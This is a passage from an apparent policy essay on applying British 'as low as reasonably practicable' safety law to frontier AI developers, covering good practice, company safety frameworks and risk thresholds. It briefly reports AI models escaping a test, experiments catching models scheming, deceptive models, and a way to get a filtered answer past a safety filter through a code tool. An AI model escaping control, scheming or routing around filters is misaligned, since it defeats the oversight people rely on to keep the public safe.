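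"Sufficiently minimize" might mean reducing the risk until any further measure would be grossly disproportionate, or getting it below a limit and then stopping. OpenAI says it has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so it is willing to make a considerable sacrifice. But the standards are OpenAI's own, and a court applying the British test would not treat meeting them as a defence in itself.

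### A duty that nobody here has drafted

Buhl and colleagues come closer than Habli and colleagues or Feakins and colleagues to drafting an ALARP duty for developers, though none of them drafts one. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could let developers choose their own safeguards, then judge from their safety cases whether they had done enough. They think this suits frontier AI better than relying on detailed rules, partly because developers know more about the technology than regulators do. A regulator could add specific rules for the risks it understood better. After an accident, it could also use the safety case to decide whether the developer had been negligent.

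A duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable (SFAIRP) would define how much safety is enough, so a regulator that rejected a safety case could explain what was missing. The regulator could name a safeguard, such as a monitor that catches 99.9 per cent of dangerous actions, and require the developer to install it or prove that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

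Parliament would still have to decide when the developer must prove this. The general duties in the 1974 Act do not require an employer to get approval before starting work. In nuclear power and some petrochemical industries, according to Buhl and colleagues, a regulator must approve a safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate a plant. Licensing seems better for models that might cause a catastrophe, since a prosecution afterwards would do little good. Feakins and colleagues' criticism suggests that the first approval should come before training, when the developer can still change the data and design cheaply. The regulator would then need inspectors who knew what safeguards other developers used at that stage and how much those safeguards cost.

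## Good practice as the first measure of what is practicable

In older industries, inspectors rarely have to work out for themselves what is reasonably practicable, because regulators and trade bodies have already written most of it down as relevant good practice. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* tells new staff that they can settle "the great majority of cases" by referring to existing good practice.

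Good practice can serve as the first measure because someone has already weighed the risk against the cost. When HSE accepts a type of guard as good practice for metal presses, it considers what the guard costs, how well it works and how much risk remains. An owner who fits the guard doesn't have to repeat that comparison. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of chemical works and other major hazards, allows a duty-holder to skip the explicit comparison if good practice fully covers the hazard, though the legal duty remains.

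Good practice would be even more useful for AI, where the result of the calculation depends heavily on a guess about probability. An inspector would not need that guess if they could point to a filter that every careful developer uses.

### What makes a practice relevant and good

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003) defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law in a particular kind of case. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, defines each word separately. A "practice" can be a piece of equipment, a training course, an inspection schedule or a method of analysing risk. "Good" means good enough to make the risk ALARP. Best practice goes beyond what the law requires, and ONR tells inspectors that they should not normally consider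 it.

A practice is "relevant" if it suits the circumstances. Inspectors seem to have overlooked this when they cited Sizewell B's 30-centimetre limit on lifting fuel against a very different type of reactor. Even if the limit was good practice at Sizewell B, that did not make it relevant to the other design.

HSE recognises a practice as good only if it takes account of the risk, the cost and what is technically feasible. The practice should remove the hazard or control it at source as far as possible, and rely as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. It also needs a clear scope. An unwritten practice can qualify if it is well defined and established across an industry, but being common is not enough. If every workshop in the country left its presses unguarded and told workers to be careful, HSE would have no reason to call that good practice.

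A duty-holder cannot defend itself just by showing that it did what everyone else did. Negligence law is slightly more lenient. The judge in *Stokes* said that an employer may follow a general practice that has been followed for a substantial time without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad. AI developers would struggle to use even this argument, since their practices are only a few years old and mishaps have already occurred.

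Recognised good practice is only a minimum. HSE warns that it may not be enough where one event could harm many people and the circumstances fall partly outside the practice's scope. The duty-holder must then apply the practice as far as it goes, look for other measures that would work, and take those that are reasonably practicable. For complex plants, HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable in Design* adds that good practice for each component is not sufficient, because joining the components can create new risks. The same could happen in an AI product where a filter checks everything a model writes and a separate tool lets the model run programs. Each might meet its own standard, yet a user could ask the model for a harmless-looking program that prints the answer the filter would have blocked.

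### The nuclear regulator's 2026 policy

The nuclear industry has had trouble with the concept of relevant good practice despite decades of experience. In 2025 the energy department commissioned a workshop on it after recognising that people sometimes misunderstood and misapplied it, according to ONR's *Exploring Relevant Good Practice in the nuclear industry* (2025). ONR then set up a policy team to clear up the misunderstandings, as it announced in *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026).

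On 30 September 2026, ONR published a policy, "Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement", partly in response to Fingleton's review. The nuclear-news website reprinted ONR's summary of the policy below Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). In the summary, ONR emphasises that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. Inspectors may look for it in approved codes of practice, published regulatory guidance, and wider industry and international sources, including non-nuclear industries. ONR says the policy will make regulation more efficient without lowering standards.

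Good practice is only a regulatory concept, so a company doesn't break the law simply by departing from it. The company may use another method if it can show that the risk is still ALARP, although ONR may ask for evidence that it protects people equally well. Courts make the final decision, and if a court decided that a company had done enough, its ruling would in effect define good practice for those circumstances.

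ONR's guide for inspectors also ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. No one has produced such a ranking for frontier AI, but the likely sources fit fairly easily into ONR's.

| Source, strongest first | Nearest candidate for frontier AI in Britain |
|---|---|
| Approved codes of practice | None |
| Guidance from the regulator that enforces the duty | HSE's planned guidance on AI at work, if it covers developers |
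| Other written sources, such as guidance from other government bodies, and national or international standards | AI Security Institute guidance, published AI standards, the EU code of practice |
| Unwritten but well-established industry practice | Measures that most developers take, as far as their safety frameworks reveal them |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) knows far more about frontier models than HSE does, but its guidance would rank third because AISI does not enforce the duty. If Parliament made AISI the regulator for developers, the same guidance would rank second. A published standard would help an inspector only if it described a control in enough detail to check. For example, a requirement to have a process for managing risk would not specify how many dangerous requests a filter may miss.

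### What the companies' frameworks have in common

Developers' own safety frameworks are the best evidence of what they do, or at least promise to do. These are published policies on how a company will test its models for severe risks and respond to them. METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published frameworks.

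| Measure in the framework | Companies out of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Internal or external oversight of the framework | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds that trigger more protection | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Set times for testing | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
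| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

An inspector could reasonably start from the top of this table. A developer with no safeguards on its released models, or no protection against model theft, would be doing less than almost everyone else in the industry. The measures at the bottom are harder to call established, but they include some of the most important ones for catastrophic risk, because a test that fails to reveal what a model can do may leave every other safeguard switched off.

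The figures reflect what the companies had published when METR compared their policies, so a company may do less or more than its framework promises. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR used.

Companies may define the same safety measure differently. OpenAI's threshold for stronger safeguards against biological weapons depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Suppose a new model helps novices far more than anything available in 2021, but no more than rival models already on the market. It would cross OpenAI's threshold but perhaps not Meta's, although METR counts both companies as having thresholds. Good practice in HSE's sense would have to specify where the threshold lies.

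The frameworks also differ in which dangers they cover. Eleven of the twelve include biological or chemical weapons, but only those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI list misalignment or loss of control by name. A developer could therefore match most of its peers without publishing a plan for a model that escapes from a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. If such an escape injured people, a court would be unlikely to excuse the developer because its competitors had left out the same danger.

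### One developer's safeguard as evidence against another

Suppose a large developer runs a filter that blocks requests for help with dangerous viruses. The filter costs £2 million a year and prevents £1.5 million of harm. A smaller rival has a model of similar ability but no filter, and a regulator prosecutes the rival under a duty like the one in the 1974 Act.

The filter isn't yet relevant good practice, because only one company uses it and it is not established across the industry. But the prosecutor can still use that company's experience as evidence. The large developer has shown that the filter is technically possible and that a company can run one without ruining its product. Its accounts show roughly what the filter costs, and its test results show how many dangerous requests the filter stops. The rival has to prove that installing one was not reasonably practicable, and it can no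 longer claim that nobody knows how to build one or that it would cost £50 million.

The rival can't plead that it is too small to afford the filter, since a duty-holder's means don't count in the test. It could make a better argument that the filter is best practice, which the law doesn't require. But under ONR's guide, it should still explain what more it could do and why it shouldn't do it. If the cost of the filter is not grossly disproportionate, the rival needs it even if it is considered best practice.

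A developer's size can still matter, because some costs don't fall with the number of users. Suppose the rival has a tenth as many users as the large developer, so its filter would avert £150,000 of harm a year. If the cost also falls with the number of users, to £200,000, the ratio of cost to benefit is still 1.33, and the rival has to install the filter. If nearly all of the cost is a fixed £2 million for engineers, the ratio is 13.3. The rival could then refuse even under a disproportion factor of 10, because it would spend as much as the large developer to protect far fewer people.

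Once most developers had such filters, the regulator could recognise them as good practice. Inspectors would then only have to ask why the rival had no filter or equivalent. Developers might have to improve older models too, since HSE expects the owner of an existing plant to compare it with current good practice and upgrade it where that is reasonably practicable. Adding a filter to a model that runs on the developer's own computers is fairly easy, but if users have already downloaded the model, the developer can't make them install anything.

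### Where the comparison breaks down

The rival's best defence is usually that its model is different. A weaker model may be unable to help with viruses, in which case the filter removes no risk. A model trained without the dangerous information may need less filtering. Nuclear inspectors face this problem less often when a company builds several reactors to one design, and ONR may let the company use its last plant as a template for the next without revisiting settled arguments. AI models vary more, since a developer's next model is seldom a copy of its last one, let alone of a competitor's.

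A company that tries something new can also be at a disadvantage. Boydon, Hewish and Lawler (2022), in *The Regulatory Challenges Of Licensing Innovation In The UK Nuclear Industry*, describe a "Catch-22" for new reactor designs. ONR told at least one company in a government competition for small reactors that it had shown no relevant operating experience, test data or good practice, which an innovative design could hardly have. A developer that removed weapons information from its training data, instead of filtering requests, might likewise have to prove that its new method was as safe as the more common filter. HSE prefers removing a hazard to controlling it, so favouring the filter simply because more companies used it would reverse HSE's priorities.

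Secrecy makes the comparison harder still. Developers have commercial reasons to hide how their safeguards work, and a detailed description could help someone get round them. The prosecutor in the example could use the large developer's costs and test results only if that developer handed them over. A regulator with the power to demand such information could publish the standard a filter must reach without revealing how any one filter works.

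The large developer may also regret having built the filter. It paid for the research, and if the regulator recognises the filter as good practice, the developer cannot easily remove it when budgets are tight. HSE does not normally accept less protection than current good practice provides. Something similar happened in the nuclear industry, where HSE, then the safety regulator, lowered its dose targets in 2006 after doses had fallen. A developer that expects this may decide not to find out whether a costly safeguard works. But a rich developer might welcome a rule that forced its competitors to buy what it already has. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether the developer thinks the regulator will enforce the standard against its competitors.

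### Whether the companies would be marking their own work

If good practice is what leading developers do, the handful of companies that lead will set the standard by which the law judges them. They could keep it low without conspiring, if each noticed that the others had not adopted some expensive measure and decided not to be the first. The standard could also fall, because all twelve frameworks allow for revision and a company can use a revision to remove a promise.

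Even rules from outside the companies would give an inspector only a partly independent standard, because they leave some of the content to developers. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, including thresholds that they define themselves. The EU code of practice also has developers define their own tiers of risk, though these must be measurable.

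An industry's practice counts as good practice only after HSE has examined and recognised it. That protects the public if the regulator can distinguish good practice from practice that merely suits the industry. But a new AI regulator might have to rely on the expertise of people who work for the developers or recently did.

An approved code of practice would do more. If a prosecutor proves that a duty-holder did not follow the relevant part of a code, the duty-holder must show that it complied with the law in some other way, or the court will find it at fault. The regulator could include a reasonably practicable measure in the code even if only one developer took it. But following a code is also enough to comply with the law on the specific matters it covers, so an outdated code would protect careless developers. In *Baker*, most of the employers could rely on an official noise limit until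 the late 1980s, even though noise within that limit damaged some workers' hearing. A code for AI could go out of date in months, so the regulator would have to revise it often or limit it to measures that stay current for longer, such as keeping tamper-proof records.

Independent standards bodies offer another way to keep companies from defining good practice for themselves. The Office for Nuclear Regulation treats the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards as good practice, and no reactor operator can rewrite those on its own. Frontier AI has no body of equivalent standing. Developers would probably also supply many of the experts for any committee that drafted AI standards, so its independence would depend on the other members.

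Borrowing standards from other industries best avoids the developers' influence, because those standards existed before the companies did. ONR's new policy lets nuclear inspectors do this, and an AI regulator could do the same. Banks and defence contractors know how to stop employees from copying valuable files, and a developer could use the same controls to protect its models. Laboratories handle dangerous viruses behind several physical barriers, and a developer could likewise run its most dangerous tests on computers with no internet connection. The borrowed practice would still have to be relevant, and no other industry has an established way to check whether a model is hiding what it can do. For that risk, the regulator would have to begin with whatever the developers had tried.

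## Whether some AI risks are too great to accept at any cost

A developer that follows all of its industry's good practice may still have a very dangerous model, and ALARP without a tolerability limit could allow the developer to go ahead. The test counts only the risk that the next measure would remove, so the remaining risk can be large even when another safeguard is available.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills a million people, an average of 500 deaths a year. The developer has already installed the best filter, and the only other safeguard on the market would cut the remaining risk by 1%, or five deaths a year. At HSE's 2003 value for preventing a death, that cut is worth about £6.7 million a year. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer need not pay more than £67 million a year. If the safeguard costs £100 million a year,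 the developer can refuse it, and the risk is then as low as reasonably practicable.

A court might avoid this result by treating a decision to withhold the model as one of the available measures, but the developer would then argue that the lost benefits were part of the sacrifice. The tolerability limit addresses the problem more directly because it applies to all of the remaining risk.

### Two limits with ALARP between them

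Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI worked out how such limits might apply to AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Many industries set two thresholds and apply ALARP to the risks between them, as in HSE's three bands. The cost of safeguards then affects what a company has to do about risks between the thresholds but does not change the upper threshold.

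Rules other than ALARP could govern risks that fall between unacceptable and broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues mention requiring the best available technology, or the consent of the people affected. They also note complaints that ALARP is vague, makes people too averse to risk and stifles innovation.

Whoever sets the upper limit should still consider what society gains from the activity, so a government that expected AI to cure many diseases could reasonably choose a higher limit than it would for a less useful technology. Once the government had set the limit, a developer could not justify exceeding it by arguing that its own model was especially valuable.

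### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds from two other kinds that are easier to apply.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computation used to train a model | 10²⁵ operations, in the EU AI Act | Picking out models that need closer scrutiny |
| Capability | What the model can do | Giving usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon | Triggering extra safeguards or a pause |
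| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | A ceiling on how far a model may raise the chance of a given loss from cybercrime | Helping to set capability thresholds, and informing major decisions |

Anyone can measure a model's computation, but it is a poor guide to danger. The model's capability is a better guide, although the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, but a company can apply one only if it can estimate the risk, and these estimates are still very unreliable.

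The paper therefore recommends that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable and then work backwards from that limit. The company builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, and uses it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without safeguards. That capability becomes the trigger. For biological weapons, the company would work out how much help an AI model could give before attacks became too likely, and then test each new model for that level of help.

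Setting the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that the results are fine. It also lets the company treat different dangers consistently. If separate teams choose capability thresholds for cyber attacks and biological weapons without a common measure of risk, one threshold may allow a hundred times as many expected deaths as the other.

However, a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work, so that one assessor estimates how much the model helps an attacker form a plan, another how much it helps them get the materials, and so on up to the release of the weapon. This would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the final estimate.

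Their main caution is that risk estimates should inform decisions but not yet determine them. Crossing a risk threshold might require the company to run more tests or to tell its board or a regulator, either of which might have a veto. This was sensible advice given the estimates available in 2024, but it weakens the upper limit considerably. If a developer can exceed the limit and carry on after a discussion, the gap in ALARP remains. The capability thresholds must then provide the limit, so the public's protection depends on where each company sets them and whether it obeys them.

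Since 2024, researchers have built numerical risk models, including nine for cyber attacks, and the EU has asked developers, in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, to apply risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin. Yet *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review from April 2026, found that companies still mostly rely on capability thresholds and often leave out the margin. Their thresholds mainly reflect whether a harm is possible and often omit outside factors that affect how likely it is. Companies have taken the last step that Koessler and colleagues recommended, which was to rely on capability thresholds, but have mostly skipped the first, which was to decide how much risk those thresholds should allow.

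### Figures from other industries

Other industries do have numerical limits on risk. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which Behrens and Özcan wrote for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, compares AI with nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In all four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to show that they meet it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses aviation as its main precedent for a numerical limit.

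| Industry | Event | Limit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Campos and colleagues |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Behrens and Özcan |
| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in a million per reactor-year | Behrens and Özcan |
| British transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million | Koessler and colleagues |
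| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion | Koessler and colleagues |

For an accident with the same number of deaths, the British and Swiss limits differ by a factor of 100,000. The limits cover different activities, but the gap also suggests that they were based on little calculation. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people already accept, such as driving, and the American nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal. Only a few, notably in shipping, systematically analyzed costs and benefits. The shipping regulators took the ratio of benefit to deaths in aviation, using company revenue to measure the benefit. Measuring benefit by revenue would work badly for AI, because the developer's revenue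 doesn't include much of the value of a scientific discovery.

Campos and colleagues want limits on AI risk to be expressed as a probability and a severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to measure, they would accept a description of the harm with a probability attached. Their example, which is an illustration and not a proposal, is a limit of 10 per cent a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Anyone who adopted that limit would be accepting a 65 per cent chance of at least one such attack in ten years. If five developers each had the same limit and reached it, the chance of at least one attack would be 41 per cent in a single year.

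Campos and colleagues' other example, also fictional, links a risk limit to a test score. If a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of cyber security tasks, the developer must protect it from theft to a specified standard, to keep the yearly chance of roughly $500 million of economic damage below 1 per cent. They add that current methods can't yet establish such links reliably.

Their rule that a developer must put development on hold if it cannot bring its safeguards up to the required level matters more here than the numbers. Under ALARP alone, the lack of a workable safeguard would be an excuse for going ahead.

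*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) defines intolerable risk qualitatively, as a risk of severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality, the economy or social values. It covers eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyber attacks to discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. It advises regulators and developers to leave generous safety margins, compare each model with a suitable base case, and accept "good, not perfect" thresholds. The paper explicitly sets no red lines of its own.

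This definition covers much more than HSE's limits, which are based on deaths. Raman and colleagues might consider a recruitment model intolerable if it illegally rejected millions of applicants because of their race, even though it killed nobody. A British limit for AI would need a separate way to express such harms, or would have to leave them to discrimination law.

### What the companies say they will accept

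At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores ran from 0, if the company did not mention the subject, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. A promise to "consider" something scored lower than a promise to do it.

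Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Almost all twelve companies scored below 10 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and these three scored highest on that measure.

| Company | Harm it describes | Probability it would accept | Score for defining acceptable risk |
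|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Named outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams | Not stated | 22% |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Not stated | 16% |
| xAI | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Not stated | 13% |

None of the twelve combined a severity with a probability. A figure such as 100 deaths does not limit risk without a probability, because the company might accept a 1 in 10 chance of them or only a 1 in 10 million chance. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and said it attached no explicit risk acceptance criteria to them. Hardly any company described seeking outside advice on how much risk to accept.

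The companies did somewhat better on their promises to stop, which are the closest thing in the frameworks to an upper limit on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each scored 50 per cent for their commitments to halt development if safeguards fell short. OpenAI said it would halt development at its critical thresholds, while xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

The scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues judged documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a terse framework would score badly. They took their criteria from Campos and colleagues, who also belong to SaferAI, an organisation that helped write the framework of G42, one of the twelve companies. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational. But the finding that no framework states a probability doesn't depend on the scoring, since readers can check it in the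 frameworks.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Several companies measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline, instead of total risk. If terrorists can already find a recipe in a library, a model that repeats it adds little danger, and banning the model because the background risk is high would be odd. Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, as long as the company states the increase in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks.

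Choosing the baseline is difficult. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. Some of these baselines rise as AI improves.

Suppose that before AI, the annual chance of an engineered pandemic was 1 in 10,000, and a rule lets a developer release any model that adds no more than another 1 in 10,000. If the developer always measures against the world before AI, the total can never pass 2 in 10,000. If it measures each model against the one before, ten successive models could each add 1 in 10,000, raising the chance to 11 in 10,000 without breaking the rule. The review calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

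The baseline can also depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic that let the companies judge their safeguards partly by what rivals do. Anthropic said in the version they assessed, which it replaced in February 2026, that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without them, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The argument that a rival will release anyway has some force for a single company's decision, but it fails as a way to set a limit because each company can point to the others while the total risk rises.

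European transport regulators use a principle, known by the French initials GAMAB, that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. This works well when a new signalling system replaces an old one, because the total risk then stays the same or falls. But a new AI model usually joins the models already in use, so the risks would still add up under a rule that each model be no worse than the last.

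A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, stops the drift for a single developer. Controlling the total risk across all developers would also require a cap on that total, which no company can impose alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found no settled way to add up the different risks of even one model, or to decide whether a single unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. HSE's approach suggests that it does, however safe the model is in other respects.

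### A harm that would fall on everyone

HSE's limits on individual risk suit a chemical works because the danger decreases with distance. If 1,000 neighbours each face the maximum risk allowed for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, the works will kill one of them every ten years on average. An AI model that exposed everyone in Britain to that risk would also meet the limit, but it would kill an average of 6,900 people a year.

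The deaths might also come all at once. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everybody, each person's risk would be exactly at the limit, and humanity would have about a 1 per cent chance of extinction from that model over a century. Everyone would be exposed to every such model, whereas few people live beside ten chemical works. Ten such models would raise the chance of extinction over a century to nearly 10 per cent.

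Limits on accidents with many victims are a better starting point, but they have to stretch a long way. HSE's criterion of 1 in 5,000 a year applies to accidents that kill 50 people. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for a million deaths is 1 in 100 million a year. The Dutch nuclear industry uses a steeper rule, in which the limit for an accident with 10 × N deaths is

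**1 in 100,000 a year ÷ N²**

so an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times less likely. For a million deaths, N is 100,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000,000,000,000,000 a year. The two rules differ by a factor of ten million, and because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, no developer could show that it met either.

It is also hard to decide what area and period a limit on AI risk should cover. The American nuclear regulator sets one limit for individuals within a mile of a plant and another for the population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues think that a limit for AI may have to cover the whole world, since developers sell their services everywhere. They also point out that measuring risk over twelve months would fit the business year but could miss a weapon that takes several years to build.

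An upper limit on risk can apply to AI as it does to industrial plants, but the plants' limits on individual risk do not transfer. An AI limit would have to cover the total risk from all the models in use and become stricter as the number of possible deaths grew. If nobody can measure the risk well enough to apply such a limit directly, a regulator could use it to decide which capabilities developers may release only with specified safeguards, leaving a wide margin for error.

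### Who should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, because companies would otherwise be deciding how much danger to impose on others. Campos and colleagues agree, and want regulators to use democratically legitimate procedures. Until regulators set thresholds, they want each company to publish its own, after consulting the public and any regulator willing to advise. Publishing a threshold would at least let outsiders see when the company relaxed it.

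British ministers made a decision of this kind about Canvey Island, and the Commons committee wants them to make one about AI. Ministers seem the right people to set the upper limit, because technical expertise cannot settle how large a chance of catastrophe a country should accept in return for better medicines. Experts can then advise on which models exceed it.

Governments have been slow to decide which AI risks are unacceptable. According to Raman and colleagues, 27 countries and the EU also announced at Seoul that they would define their own thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. More than a year after that summit, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still listed how to define acceptable risk in a way that relates to actual harm as an unsolved problem.

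Even a government that settled on a limit would control only part of the risk. Ministers could keep a model off the British market, but that would not protect people in Britain from a pandemic that somebody abroad started with the same model.

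## Weighing catastrophic harm when the probability is unknown

To apply ALARP, a developer compares the cost of a safeguard with the risk it removes. For a catastrophe that has never happened, nobody knows how large that risk is. Feakins and colleagues start from an extreme case, in which releasing a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. They write that the severity would then "appear to be infinite", and they think ALARP eases this problem.

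If the harm really is infinitely severe, a safeguard that removes even a billionth of the chance of it has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost is out of proportion to that. ALARP would then require the developer to buy every such safeguard on the market and still withhold the model, because withholding it removes whatever chance is left.

Treating extinction as infinitely severe also makes it impossible to compare safeguards. One that halves the chance of extinction and one that cuts it by a millionth would both be infinitely valuable. Nor could a duty-holder follow HSE's rule to subtract any risk a measure creates elsewhere. Suppose a developer lets fewer people examine its model to prevent theft, which makes outside researchers less likely to notice that the model is deceptive. The developer would have to subtract one infinity from another, which has no definite answer.

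ALARP can help only if the harm has a finite value or if someone judges the matter without arithmetic. The official method gives a finite value because it starts from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk. At £2 million a life, a reduction of 1 in a billion is worth a fifth of a penny to each person, or £16 million across eight billion people. With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to spend up to £160 million to remove a 1-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. This figure leaves out the people who would never be born and whatever the living would pay for humanity to outlast them. Someone who cares a lot about those things will want a much higher figure, but it can still be finite.

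A court might also avoid the problem by dismissing a negligible chance of extinction on the grounds used in *Porter*, where the Court of Appeal refused to count a "fanciful or hypothetical" risk. This is probably closest to what Feakins and colleagues want. But the court would then excuse the developer without comparing the risk with the cost of a safeguard. The argument also fails if the chance is small but real.

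Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, describe the severity more carefully, as having an unknown limit. They write for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, but the views are their own. They point out that a collapsing bridge will not kill a billion people and that its builders can estimate the worst that could happen, whereas AI developers don't know the limit on the harm they could cause. An unknown limit is easier to handle than an infinite one, since a developer can at least repeat the calculation for a thousand deaths, a million and a billion.

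### A £200 million safeguard

If the harm is finite, the answer depends mostly on its probability. In an invented example, releasing a model might cause one million deaths, which at £2 million a life is £2 trillion of harm. A safeguard costing £200 million would halve the probability of these deaths. Its expected benefit is therefore £1 trillion multiplied by their probability without the safeguard.

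| Chance without the safeguard | Benefit of the safeguard | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £1 million | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | £10 million | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £100 million | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £1 billion | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100 | £10 billion | 0.02 |

A developer that accepts the estimate in the top row can refuse the safeguard under any disproportion factor HSE has suggested, but one that accepts the estimate in the bottom row would have to buy it even if it cost fifty times as much.

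The developer can also turn the calculation round and ask how likely the catastrophe must be before the law requires the safeguard:

**lowest chance at which the safeguard is required = cost ÷ (disproportion factor × share of the risk removed × value of the harm)**

The threshold is 1 in 5,000 with a factor of 1 and 1 in 50,000 with a factor of 10. The interpretation of "gross" therefore changes the threshold only about tenfold, while the chances in the table differ by a factor of 10,000.

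The other figures are guesses too. If the safeguard removes only 5 per cent of the risk instead of half, the threshold with a factor of 10 rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000, the same as with a factor of 1 and a safeguard that removes half the risk. Overestimating how well the safeguard works can therefore cancel the entire margin that Lord Justice Asquith's "gross disproportion" gives the public.

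### What British guidance says

HSE wrote its guidance on uncertainty in 2001 with chemicals and modified organisms in mind, but much of it fits AI. The guidance distinguishes uncertainty, where a regulator knows what might go wrong but not how likely or how bad it would be, from ignorance, where the regulator has missed something altogether. Research can reduce uncertainty. HSE recommends dealing with ignorance by consulting people from many disciplines and publishing the reasoning early, so that someone outside might spot what the regulator missed.

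Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventive action. HSE invokes the principle only when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment. A good reason can be evidence or a plausible account of how the harm would come about. HSE would accept a close resemblance to something already known to be dangerous, or a sound theory that other scientists have checked where necessary.

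If a developer's own tests showed its model guiding a novice through growing a dangerous virus, the results would be such a reason. The case is harder to make for scheming, because although experiments have caught models doing it, the path from there to a million deaths is much more conjectural. HSE would not require proof of that path. It does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although it gives some weight to a thorough search that keeps finding nothing.

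Once the principle applies, HSE replaces the missing probability with a credible scenario, which may be the most likely bad case or the worst possible one, depending on how uncertain the assessors are. For instance, if scientists suspect that a chemical causes cancer, HSE may assume that exposure will cause it. Where the likelihood is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and concentrates on the consequences.

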